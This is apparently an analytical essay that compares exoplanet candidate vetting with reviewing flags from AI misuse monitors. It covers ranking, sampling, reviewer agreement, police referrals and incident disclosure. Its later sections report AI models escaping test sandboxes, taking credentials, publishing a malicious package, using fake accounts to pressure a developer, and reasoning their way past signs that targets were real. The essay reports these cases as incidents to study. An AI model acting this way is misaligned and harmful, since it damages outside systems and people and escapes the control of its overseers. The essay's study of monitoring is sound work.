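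To test its scores directly, a company would group investigated flags by score and count how many in each group turned out to be real. Astronomers have checked RAVEN in roughly this way. Cowing (2025), in *RAVEN*, summarises a test on 1,361 TESS candidates that astronomers had already classified. Of the candidates that scored above 0.9, 97% were planets, though only 66% of the planets in the test scored that high.

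As another check, Lafarga and colleagues' vetted list includes 360 known or confirmed planets and seven known eclipsing binaries. Each of these settled cases had a planet probability of at least 0.9, and about 2% were not planets. The scores therefore look cautious, but more than 500 other candidates on the same official TESS list remain undecided and may include harder cases.

An AI company would face the same selection problem, because only investigated flags have known outcomes. If reviewers investigate the most alarming flags first, the monitor will seem more accurate than it is, so they should also investigate some flags at random in each range of scores. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of flags in the top range are correct, reviewers would have to investigate about 300 of them and find no mistakes.

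### Repeated flags on one account

Several flags on one account justify a smaller increase in probability than several candidates around one star, because innocent flags cluster on particular accounts. A security researcher or crime novelist may trigger a monitor every week for the same harmless reason.

A hypothetical service has a million accounts. In any given week, an attacker has a 50% chance of being flagged, a security worker 30%, and anyone else 0.1%.

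| Account holders | Accounts | Flagged in one week | Flagged in both of two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Security workers | 10,000 | 3,000 | 900 |
| Everyone else | 989,900 | 990 | 1 |

Attackers hold 1.2% of the accounts flagged in one week and only 2.7% of those flagged in both weeks. If the same number of false flags fell at random across all harmless accounts, about 16 harmless accounts would be flagged in both weeks, and 61% of the accounts flagged twice would belong to attackers. Treating repeated flags as independent would therefore greatly overstate the probability that an account flagged twice belongs to an attacker.

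A second flag raises the probability of misuse more if the innocent explanation for the first flag can't also explain the second. Security work might explain repeated network scans, for example, but not a request for help with selling stolen passwords. Reviewers can also use the test that Tripp's agent applied to the 2026 data. If the first flags suggest that a user is targeting a particular company, reviewers can look for that company in the account's later conversations, including those the monitor did not flag.

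## Spending scarce telescope time

For most candidates, astronomers cannot get the false positive probability (FPP) low enough from the survey's own data to accept them as planets, so they turn to other telescopes. *Resources Needed for Planetary Confirmation and Characterization*, written by Ciardi, Pepper and colleagues around the launch of TESS in 2018, sets out a sequence of checks for TESS candidates. Each check rules out a particular kind of look-alike, and only the candidates that pass are observed with a telescope whose time is scarcer.

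### From old photographs to precise velocities

The first checks need no new observations. Nearby stars drift across the sky, so an old photograph can show what lies behind a star's present position. A 1955 image showed that no background star now lies behind K2-136, which has a transiting planet. Observers also post their results on a shared website, ExoFOP, so that others don't repeat the same observations. Rerunning the vetting tests also helps. In *Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical Validation of TESS*, Collier, Giacalone and colleagues (2026) ran 584 official candidates through an automated pipeline, and 88 failed its tests for eclipsing binaries.

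Next, astronomers can use a ground-based telescope less than a metre wide to find out which star dims. Several stars often share one of TESS's large pixels, but a sharper camera can measure each star separately at the predicted time of the dip. The telescope doesn't have to detect the transit itself, because a faint neighbour must dim by much more than the total does. A neighbour that supplies 1% of the light must dim by 5% to cause a dip of 500 parts per million in the total, and a small telescope that measures brightness to 1% can detect that. If no neighbour dims, the signal comes from the target or from a star too close to it to separate. Bright neighbours are harder to exclude because they need to dim less. In the GJ 774 system, a planet crossing the fainter star would dim it by only 0.1%.

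A quick spectrum then shows what kind of star the target is. If it is a giant, the dip may come from a small star crossing it, which can cause as shallow a dip as an Earth-sized planet crossing a Sun-like star. Two sets of spectral lines reveal a second star. If there is only one set, two spectra taken on opposite sides of the orbit can show whether the target is moving at several kilometres a second, which would require a companion far heavier than a planet.

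Astronomers use high-resolution imaging to look for companions that an ordinary image blurs into the target. Adaptive optics corrects for air turbulence with a flexible mirror, while speckle imaging combines many very short exposures. On telescopes 3 to 10 metres wide, these methods can separate stars 0.01 to 0.1 arcseconds apart. An image with no visible companion is also useful, because it limits how bright an unseen one could be at each distance from the target.

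The last step measures the candidate's mass. A planet pulls its star around their common centre of mass, so the star moves slightly towards and away from Earth and its spectral lines shift. For a circular orbit seen edge-on, the speed rises and falls around its average by

*K* ≈ 28.4 × *m* / ∛(*P* × *M*²) metres per second

where *m* is the planet's mass in Jupiters, *P* its period in years and *M* the star's mass in Suns. Jupiter on a ten-day orbit would move the Sun at 94 metres per second. Earth moves it at 0.09.

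The table gives the minimum telescope time Ciardi and colleagues expected for the stars that TESS samples every two minutes. The last column gives the hours per candidate.

| Step | Telescope width | Candidates | Total hours | Hours per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching neighbours for dips | Under 1 m | 5,000 | 5,000–10,000 | 1–2 |
| Spectrum | 1–4 m | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| High-resolution image | 4–10 m | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
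| Precise velocities | 1–10 m | 200 | 2,000 | 10 |

The whole sequence takes 9,000 to 14,000 hours, while precise velocities for all 5,000 candidates would take 50,000 hours at the same rate. Ciardi and colleagues expected nearly 2,000 of the candidates to be real planets, so their plan left about nine in ten of those planets without a measured mass.

Delay makes follow-up harder. Astronomers predict future transits by counting forward in whole periods, so any error in the period accumulates. If the measured period of a ten-day planet is wrong by five minutes, the prediction will be off by an hour and a half after six months. For planets that TESS saw transit only two or three times, Ciardi and colleagues warn that the error may grow to several hours in that time, and that astronomers eventually lose track of the transits.

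### Small planets and faint stars

Measuring a star's velocity precisely requires a lot of light. Santerne, Moutou and colleagues (2015), in *SOPHIE velocimetry of Kepler transit candidates*, used SOPHIE, a spectrograph on a 1.93-metre telescope in southern France. They observed only stars brighter than magnitude 14.7 (higher magnitudes are fainter), for which SOPHIE can measure velocities to a precision of about 20 metres per second within an hour. Nearly half of Kepler's candidates orbit fainter stars.

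At that limit, averaging the errors down to 0.09 metres per second, the wobble an Earth twin causes in its star, would take about 50,000 one-hour exposures, or more than five years of continuous observing, even if the star and the instrument were perfectly steady. Larger telescopes and better spectrographs reduce the time, but the plan for TESS assumed a precision of 1 to 10 metres per second, at least ten times too coarse to show an Earth twin in a single measurement.

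A weak signal may also be noise. Ciardi and colleagues consider this the most difficult case, because observers can spend a lot of time trying to confirm a planet that isn't there. They usually can't look for the dip again from the ground, where brightness measurements are less precise than from space, and time on other space telescopes is expensive. Velocity measurements can set an upper limit on a planet's mass, but they can't distinguish a very light planet from no planet. Ciardi and colleagues therefore recommend that observers decide before follow-up begins what would make a detection likely, unlikely or ambiguous, and when to stop.

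### How often an image changes the verdict

Astronomers can validate a candidate statistically even if nobody can measure its mass, but their success often depends on having an image. Collier and colleagues used TRICERATOPS to calculate the false positive probability of 443 TESS candidates, 264 of which had high-resolution images. They then repeated the calculation without the images, changing nothing else.

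The final list has 80 validated planets, 68 of them with images. Without the images, 49 of the 68 (72%) would have failed to meet the 1.5% threshold. All 22 planets less than 1.7 times as wide as Earth needed the image to meet it, compared with two of the six more than four times as wide.

The 72% covers only candidates that eventually passed. Of all 264 imaged candidates, 49 (19%) went from possible to validated planets because of the images. The share is probably somewhat higher, because Collier and colleagues left out 23 passing candidates that other teams were already studying. At half an hour per image, each changed verdict took about 2.7 hours of telescope time.

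The images changed some verdicts without changing the probabilities much. None of the 49 would have counted as a false positive without its image. TOI-1432 b was already 98% likely to be a planet before its image lowered its false positive probability from 1.9% to 0.05%. The change was larger for TOI-4324 b, whose false positive probability fell from 13% to less than one in 100 million. These probabilities leave out the chance that a signal is noise, which an image does little to rule out.

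Nearly all the doubt the images removed was about a possible unseen companion star bound to the target, usually one with its own transiting planet. Such a planet would be real but larger than it seemed, because the target's light makes the dip in brightness shallower. Unrelated background stars had contributed very little doubt even before the images were taken.

Imaging lowered the FPP for 88% of all 264 candidates imaged. But an image can also count against a candidate by revealing a companion. Collier and colleagues excluded 13 candidates that met the FPP thresholds because images or Gaia satellite measurements suggested a companion that the calculation had left out.

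Images also left other doubts. Among the 231 candidates that would have missed the threshold without an image, the share whose main alternative explanation was a known neighbouring star rose from 19% before imaging to 41% afterwards. The small telescopes that watch neighbouring stars for dips in brightness can address some of that doubt.

Collier and colleagues validated 25.8% of the candidates that had images and 6.7% (12 of 179) of those that did not. Any tendency for astronomers to image the candidates that already looked best seems to explain little of this difference, because the rate for the imaged candidates was only 7.2% when the images were left out. Access to a large telescope therefore strongly influenced which candidates became official planets.

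### A growing queue

On 8 September 2026, the NASA Exoplanet Archive listed 8,148 TESS candidates. Three days later it listed 936 confirmed TESS planets, including statistically validated ones. In October, a batch of 70 new planets took the TESS total past 1,000, according to *(More Than) One Thousand TESS Planets!*, an announcement from IPAC, the Caltech centre that runs the archive.

The list of 8,148 candidates appears to include some that astronomers have since confirmed or rejected, so fewer than that are still awaiting confirmation. Cartier (2026) reported in May that a new search had found 10,000 potential planets, more than double the number of TESS candidates then awaiting confirmation. The backlog was therefore below 5,000, and adding all 10,000 would at least triple it.

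Other searches add to the demand for telescope time. NASA reports that ExoMiner++ identified 7,000 TESS candidates on its initial run, and each needs follow-up. Ciardi and colleagues estimated that following up Kepler's candidates took 2,000 to 3,000 telescope-nights from 2009 to 2015, and that TESS would need more than 10,000 once astronomers had searched its full-frame images.

Two more space telescopes, the European Space Agency's PLATO and NASA's Roman, will lengthen the queue. Dallas and colleagues, who described both missions as upcoming in October 2026, give estimates of at least 260,000 bright stars for PLATO and about 59 million stars for Roman. The Roman figure is some 300 times the number of stars Kepler observed.

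PLATO's main targets are of magnitude 13 or brighter, so spectrographs can measure many of its planets. Roman's sample extends to magnitude 21, where stars are roughly 300 times fainter than those at SOPHIE's limit. If one Roman star in 1,000 produced a candidate (an invented rate), there would be 59,000 candidates. Imaging each for half an hour would fill every night on one telescope for ten years, and stars this faint would need longer exposures.

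AI agents have made detection easy enough for amateurs. OpenAI's *Searching for distant planets with Astra*, published on 24 November 2026, describes two people who searched public Kepler and TESS data with the company's AI tools. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *业余天文爱好者用AI“挖星* (2026), gives the details. Kevin Bond, an engineer at OpenAI, used the coding agent Codex to combine published search methods into one program. One agent picked out signals and another examined them. The program returned more than 200 signals from about 100,000 Kepler stars, and ten of those signals came from known planets. Ethan Byrd, who founded an email start-up, used Astra to search about 19 million stars and found 49 candidates in a first pass. He has submitted the strongest to the TESS team.

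An astronomer at the SETI Institute repeated Bond's search and recovered his two most promising signals. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *코덱스 쓴 아마추어 천문학자, NASA 자료서 외계행성 후보 찾았지만 확정은 아직 없다*, relays two reservations. Both searches used the same light curves, so their agreement makes a software error unlikely but can't rule out an eclipsing binary. Finding ten known planets also doesn't show how many of the other signals are false, and OpenAI's post doesn't give that rate. None of the new candidates has been confirmed yet, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's Codex, Astra Help Astronomers Spot Possible Exoplanets* (2026) notes, and confirmation may take months or years.

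Repeating such a search on other stars takes mostly computing time, but even the first ground-based check takes one to two hours of telescope time per signal. For Bond's 190 or so new signals, that would be 190 to 380 hours. Unless follow-up capacity also grows, easier detection mainly adds to the number of signals waiting to be checked.

### Choosing what to observe

Ciardi and colleagues recommend that a central office rank the candidates. It would weigh how likely each explanation is, what the next observation costs and how valuable the planet would be if real, then revise the ranking after each new result. They don't give a formula, but a simple one is

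priority = probability × value ÷ cost

In an invented example, an observer has 12 hours and ten candidates of each of three kinds, all equally valuable.

| Kind | Chance of being a planet | Hours per candidate | Expected planets per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5 | 0.19 |
| B | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 10% | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The ten B candidates take ten hours and should yield five planets. The last two hours are enough for four C candidates, which brings the expected total to 5.4. An observer who starts with the most probable candidates can check only two A candidates in ten hours, for 1.9 expected planets. Spending the last two hours on B candidates would raise that to 2.9.

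The order can reverse when some planets are worth more than others. Suppose an A planet is worth three times as much as the others because its star is bright enough for the James Webb Space Telescope to study the planet's atmosphere. A's priority then rises to 0.57, above B's. Observing two A candidates and two B candidates gives an expected value of 6.7, compared with 5.4 for the original order.

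The best order also depends on the observer's goal. An observer who wanted to settle as many candidates as possible, whether or not they were planets, would observe all ten of kind C and then seven of kind B. That would settle 17 candidates instead of 14, but the expected number of planets found would be only 4.5.

The telescope time in the formula should be an average that allows for stopping early. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being a planet and a mass measurement takes ten hours. Measuring every such candidate would take 100 hours per planet found. If a half-hour spectrum first rules out 80% of the false positives, only 28% of candidates go on to the mass measurement. The average time falls to 3.3 hours per candidate, or 33 hours per planet.

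### Verdicts from a biased sample

Ranking leaves some kinds of candidate without verdicts. The observer in the example will never reach A or C as long as new B candidates keep arriving. If C candidates really had a 30% chance of being planets, they would yield 0.6 planets per hour and belong at the top of the list, but the observer wouldn't find this out without observing any of them.

Astronomers favour promising candidates around bright stars, so most verdicts are about those candidates. ExoMiner++ took many of its training labels from the TESS follow-up programme, and what it learned from them may not hold for faint stars. Tests on the same labels can also make a classifier look better than it is. If 95 of every 100 candidates with verdicts are planets, a program that labels every candidate a planet is right 95% of the time.

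Two surveys of Kepler candidates show how much the choice of sample can matter. Désert and colleagues observed 51 candidates with the Spitzer infrared telescope and estimated a false-positive rate of 1.3%. Santerne and colleagues point out that 33 of those candidates were in systems with several candidates, where false positives are rare, and that only two were giant planets.

Santerne and colleagues instead set out to determine whether each Kepler candidate that met three fixed criteria was a planet, however promising it looked. The star had to be brighter than magnitude 14.7, the dip between 0.4% and 3% deep, and the period shorter than 400 days. These criteria selected 129 giant-planet candidates. Other teams had already established that 30 were planets, and Santerne's team observed most of the rest with SOPHIE.

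| Verdict | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Planet | 45 |
| Brown dwarf (an object between a planet and a star in mass) | 3 |
| Target star is an eclipsing binary | 48 |
| Eclipsing binary diluted by another star's light | 15 |
| Unsolved | 18 |

Santerne and colleagues estimated that 54.6 ± 6.5% of the candidates were false positives, assuming that a quarter of the unsolved cases were faint binaries. The rate would be 51% if all the unsolved cases were planets and 65% if none were.

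In 2013, Fressin and colleagues modelled the stars in Kepler's field and predicted a false-positive rate of 17.7% for giant planets. They left out undiluted eclipsing binaries because they assumed vetting would easily reject V-shaped dips, but the catalogues contained many candidates with such dips. The 54.6% rate does not apply to Kepler's smaller candidates, because undiluted binaries seldom cause dips as shallow as theirs.

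The SOPHIE programme also raised doubts about Kepler-86 b, a statistically validated planet that may be a triple star. The programme took six years and more than 640 hours of exposure on 154 stars, about four hours per star, although two or three spectra were enough to identify most of the binaries. Even so, the sample left out the fainter stars, and SOPHIE could not detect a binary that supplied less than about 5% of the light.

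Observers can keep a ranking and still learn about low-ranked candidates by reserving some time for a random selection. In the invented example, observing 30 randomly chosen C candidates would take 15 hours. About three would be planets if the assumed 10% is right, and about nine if the true figure is 30%, a difference that is usually large enough to tell the two rates apart. When astronomers combine these verdicts with the others, they can weight each by the inverse of its chance of selection, as Pinterest does with the content it samples.

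## Confirming a flagged AI case

Astronomers accept a mass measurement as confirmation of a planet because it comes from different evidence than the dip in brightness, and because they agree on what the result means. Reviewers of AI flags have no single equivalent measurement. They have to find out whether the flagged words or actions occurred, whether these did harm or broke a rule, and whether the person or model intended harm. Evidence that is enough to settle one of these questions often doesn't settle the others.

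### What a log can settle

A company's log normally shows whether a user typed a message or an agent ran a command, but it may not show what happened outside the company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The upload would have looked much the same in the log if the registry had been simulated, so someone had to check how the network was set up to know that the registry was real.

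A log is also useful only to people who can read it. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the attorney general of British Columbia complained that OpenAI would not give the province the conversations of the person who carried out a school shooting there. In a Brazilian case described in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the defendant's lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, a story that the model helped to invent could look like the user's own plan.

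### Whether it was harmful

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shows how much depends on judgement even when nobody disputes what the log contains. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that human reviewers then considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026, according to police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25.

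Fortune (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI staff had debated whether to alert the authorities. Survivors and victims' families have since sued. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR's Bond (2026) reports that they allege the company's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations department overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations or politics played any part.

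OpenAI had loosened its criteria in the months before O'Leary's letter. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before reviewers can see a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police, based on the same conversations that had not met the old criteria.

Figures on how often reviewers disagree are scarce. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes several stages of human review for threats of violence but gives no rate of agreement. The nearest figure is the 71% to 77% agreement among the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies about mental health. Suppose that each case has a correct answer, that two reviewers are each right with probability *a*, and that their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

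*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

An agreement rate of 75% implies that each reviewer is right about 85% of the time. A majority vote of three reviewers would then be right 94% of the time. Voting helps when reviewers overlook or misread something. If they disagree about what "credible" means, the company has to clarify the rule, because more votes would only show which reading is more popular.

Agreement can also look better than it is when reviewers dismiss most flags. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 flags and each upholds 50, but they have only 25 of these in common. They agree on 95% of the flags, yet each rejects half of what the other considers real. A company that publishes agreement rates should therefore also report the rate for flags that at least one reviewer upheld.

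### Whether anyone meant it

Intent is the hardest part to confirm. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's monitoring software flagged conversations in which a Florida user allegedly described a plan to attack a sheriff's office. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), an employee read the conversations, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the local police. They arrested the user, who the sheriff said admitted treating Claude like a diary. The charge is making a written threat, so even a conviction would not show that the user would have carried out the attack.

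A model's written reasoning is the closest thing to evidence of its intent. Anthropic used this reasoning to work out how the models in its July disclosure responded to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a company's database | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
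| Claude Mythos 5 | Published the malicious package | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded late in the run that the target was real, and stopped |

Early in its reasoning, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then treated the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the scenario was staged. This may have been an honest mistake, or the model may have been looking for a reason to continue. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a fault in the model's aims or conduct). By the end of August, it had added two alignment problems to its explanation: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

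The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they detected the test.

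A model's reasoning is not independent evidence of its intent, because the same model produced it. A person's explanation of their own actions has the same weakness. There may be no test of intent equivalent to the mass measurement that helps confirm a planet. Reviewers can still confirm what happened and what harm it did, but they can only estimate the probability that the model intended it. The malicious package did the same damage whatever the model believed the registry was. The remedy does depend on what the model believed, because a confused model needs clearer instructions and a sealed test environment, while a reckless one needs different training.

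### Ways to follow up

Reviewers have several ways to learn more about a flag. The times and privacy costs in the table are rough judgements, not published figures.

| Follow-up | What it can show | Time | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider account history | Whether the flag belongs to a pattern or has an innocent context | Minutes to hours | High, because reviewers read unrelated private conversations |
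| Rerunning the situation | Whether a model repeats the behaviour | Hours, mostly computing | Low for the company's own tests, higher for a customer's session |
| Outside records | What happened beyond the log, or who is behind an account | Hours to weeks | Low for public records, high for another company's data |
| Contact with those affected | Whether they suffered damage | Days to weeks | Tells others about the incident, and perhaps about the user |
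| Independent investigation | Whether the company's own verdict is right | Weeks to months | Gives outsiders access to the logs |

OpenAI's reviewers consult the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, but the company limits how much user information they can see. An account also shows only part of a user's history if that user has another account. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account after OpenAI banned the first, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered it only after the attacker's name became public.

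A model, unlike a person, can be put through the same situation again. In Anthropic's records, Opus 4.7 recognised a real target in four runs of one test and continued every time. Those runs don't establish how often the model continues, because Anthropic was searching for break-ins and would not have counted a run in which the model recognised the target and stopped before entering. To estimate that rate, Anthropic would need to make a fixed number of new runs in a sealed environment and count every result.

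Outside records can turn a weak suspicion into a strong case. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts and led to the website of a supposed Israeli think tank, where investigators found academic work copied from elsewhere and posted under false names. Because such a website is public, anyone can check the evidence without reading a private conversation.

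Contacting those affected may be the only way to learn about damage, and it lets them protect themselves. Anthropic notified the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

An outside investigator can provide evidence closer to the independent evidence that astronomers expect. Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. This is too much effort for most flags, but it suits a few serious incidents in which the company is judging its own product.

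### Referrals to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or at least two a day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this is roughly one referral per million users or fewer. Rijo points out that OpenAI published the number without a baseline. It did not give the previous quarter's total or any earlier one, the countries involved, the number of arrests or charges, or the number of conversations it had examined. If the total rises next quarter, outsiders won't know whether users made more threats, the monitor became more sensitive or reviewers applied looser criteria.

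For other subjects, OpenAI already publishes figures that people can compare over time. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child safety in the first half of 2026 and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. A first Community Safety Report on violence, covering July to December 2026, is due in early 2027, with updates every six months. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

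OpenAI also claims that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories as support. One is about the Brazilian case, in which the authorities accused a man of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag. He denies guilt. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter it is supposed to illustrate. The other story is about cyberstalking in Florida.

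Two chosen examples can't show how reliable the referrals are. OpenAI could ask the police what they found in a random sample of referrals. If 40 of 50 sampled referrals involved a credible threat, the estimated reliability would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%.

The outcome may not reveal whether a referral to the police was right. If the police prevent an attack, the result can look the same as if the person had never intended one. Astronomers don't have this problem, because a planet keeps orbiting whether or not they observe it. A decision not to refer someone attracts attention only if an attack follows, so the public learned about the Tumbler Ridge account but not about similar accounts whose owners harmed nobody.

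Anthropic's Florida referral is a single documented case and doesn't show how many referrals the company has made in total. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company also shared intelligence with authorities, where appropriate, about organised misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This misuse included cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance, which usually leave more outside records than a private threat does.

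### From event to disclosure

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to start searching the transcripts of its own past tests two days later. By 24 July it had identified three cybersecurity incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs. It began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

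The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic noticed it about three months later and disclosed it only six days after that. During those months, a company whose credentials a model had taken didn't know it needed to change them. Faster reviewers would have made little difference because nothing had been flagged for them to review. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped.

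A fourth incident took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates it to January and attributes it to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. The company disclosed the incident on 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

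Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a completeness as low as 47%. The four were also not a random sample of possible incidents, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search.

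Outsiders brought some of OpenAI's 19 published agent cases to light, and the company discovered or disclosed most of them only months later. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI named the agencies on 29 September, about three months after its models accessed them. AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* covers another September disclosure, about agents that interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways.

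The number of published cases therefore depends on when companies search and what they decide to publish, as well as on how often models misbehave. If companies published the dates when each event happened, was discovered and was disclosed, that would help outsiders distinguish these factors. It would also show whether monitoring was getting faster.

### Ranking by severity and delay

Observers with limited telescope time can rank candidates by probability times value, divided by cost. For AI flags, the value of a review depends on how bad the harm would be and how soon it might happen. One way to include both is

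priority = *p* × *H* × *λ* ÷ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the flag is real, *H* is the size of the harm, *λ* is the chance that a real case leads to harm on any given day, and *t* is the number of hours a review takes. The product *p* × *H* × *λ* is the expected harm from leaving the flag unreviewed for one more day. Smith's rule, a similar result from scheduling theory, minimises the total penalty for waiting by putting the jobs with the highest waiting penalty per hour of work first.

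In the following invented example, one unit of harm is the damage from a typical spam campaign.

| Flag | *p* | *H* | *λ* | *t* (hours) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to attack a workplace | 10% | 10,000 | 5% | 4 | 12.5 |
| Spam campaign | 95% | 1 | 100% | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Early research on a dangerous pathogen | 10% | 100,000 | 0.05% | 4 | 1.25 |

The threat comes first, although it is probably not real. Ranking flags by probability alone would put every spam campaign ahead of it. The pathogen case could do ten times as much harm as the attack but would take much longer to develop, so reviewers can handle it after the other two.

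If new threats and spam campaigns keep arriving, reviewers who follow the formula strictly will never reach a lower-priority flag. A limit on how long any flag may wait would prevent this. Reviewers should also recalculate *λ* when they learn something new, such as that the user has bought equipment.

The numbers for harm are value judgements, and small probabilities of huge harms can dominate the ranking. Raising the harm in the pathogen case to ten million would move that case to the top without any new evidence. A company should agree on the harm scale before it sees individual cases, and check how much the order changes when it multiplies or divides these numbers by ten.

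### The cost of a wrong referral

An astronomer who follows up a false positive wastes a night of telescope time, but the star is unaffected. A company that wrongly reports a user to the police can injure an innocent person. The ranking formula only decides which flags to review first, so reviewers need a separate rule for whether to refer. If a referral prevents a share *e* of the harm in a real case, and a wrong referral does harm *W*, a referral is worthwhile on average when

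*p* × *H* × *e* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

Suppose the harm a referral would prevent is 50 times as bad as a wrong referral. The rule then favours calling the police whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. At that threshold, 50 of every 51 people reported would be innocent. Some people would accept this to prevent a mass shooting. Others would object that nobody should face a police investigation on a 2% suspicion, whatever the average benefit, and would set a minimum probability that applies however severe the harm.

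The company doesn't control *W*, because the harm depends on what the police do. A quiet conversation with officers may do the person little harm, while the man in Brazil spent 54 days in custody and has not been found guilty in the reported proceedings. OpenAI operates in many countries, so one threshold cannot suit every police force. Reports can also discourage people from confiding violent thoughts they would never act on, including people who might otherwise have accepted help.

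Sometimes a company decides that referring a whole category of cases to the police would do too much harm. Under its earlier policy, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

The benefit of a referral is also uncertain. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that a single call to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). In the formula, this is a claim that *e* was large. The flag came eight months before the attack, leaving time for the police to act but also for a person's plans to change.

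Knowing the outcome makes the decision look easier than it was. If 1,000 flagged accounts had contained similar conversations and one owner had gone on to kill, a rule that caught that person would have referred 999 others to the police. The case for referral would have been much stronger with only ten such accounts. OpenAI could help to clarify how many there were by publishing the number of accounts it banned for violence in the same period and how many of them met its old and new criteria.

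### Reviewing low-ranked and unflagged items

As with planet candidates, reviewers should check a random sample of low-ranked flags, both to test the ranking and to avoid biased labels. A further reason for AI flags is that Anthropic's reviewers have dismissed correct flags as false positives in the past, and such mistakes stay hidden unless someone rechecks the dismissed flags.

Suppose reviewers dismiss 10,000 flags a month. A second group rereads 300 of them, chosen at random, without knowing the first verdict, and finds that three were real. This suggests that about 1% of the dismissals, or 100 a month, were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 290 a month. At ten minutes per flag, the check takes 50 hours. The second group should also read some upheld flags, or its members will know that every flag they see was dismissed.

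Some reviews should go to a sample of unflagged items, because a monitor may miss an entire kind of harm. To limit the loss of privacy, a language model could read the sample first. People could then read only the items it marks as suspicious and a small random selection of the rest, in case the model misses the same harms as the monitor.

Random reviews will seldom find the rarest incidents. Even if ten of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts had contained a break-in, a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of including one. Reading a few transcripts from every test environment would have been more useful, because the faulty internet connection was part of the environment and could have shown up in harmless runs too. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, much as Kepler's instrumental false alarms clustered on certain detectors.

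### Acting before confirmation

Some harm happens faster than anyone can investigate it. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package automatically, about an hour after it appeared. By then 15 systems had run it, and more would probably have done so if PyPI had waited for a person to confirm the problem. Anthropic also stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its own investigation, when it had found suspicious transcripts but had not yet identified all three incidents. If the suspicion had been wrong, the company would have lost a few days of testing.

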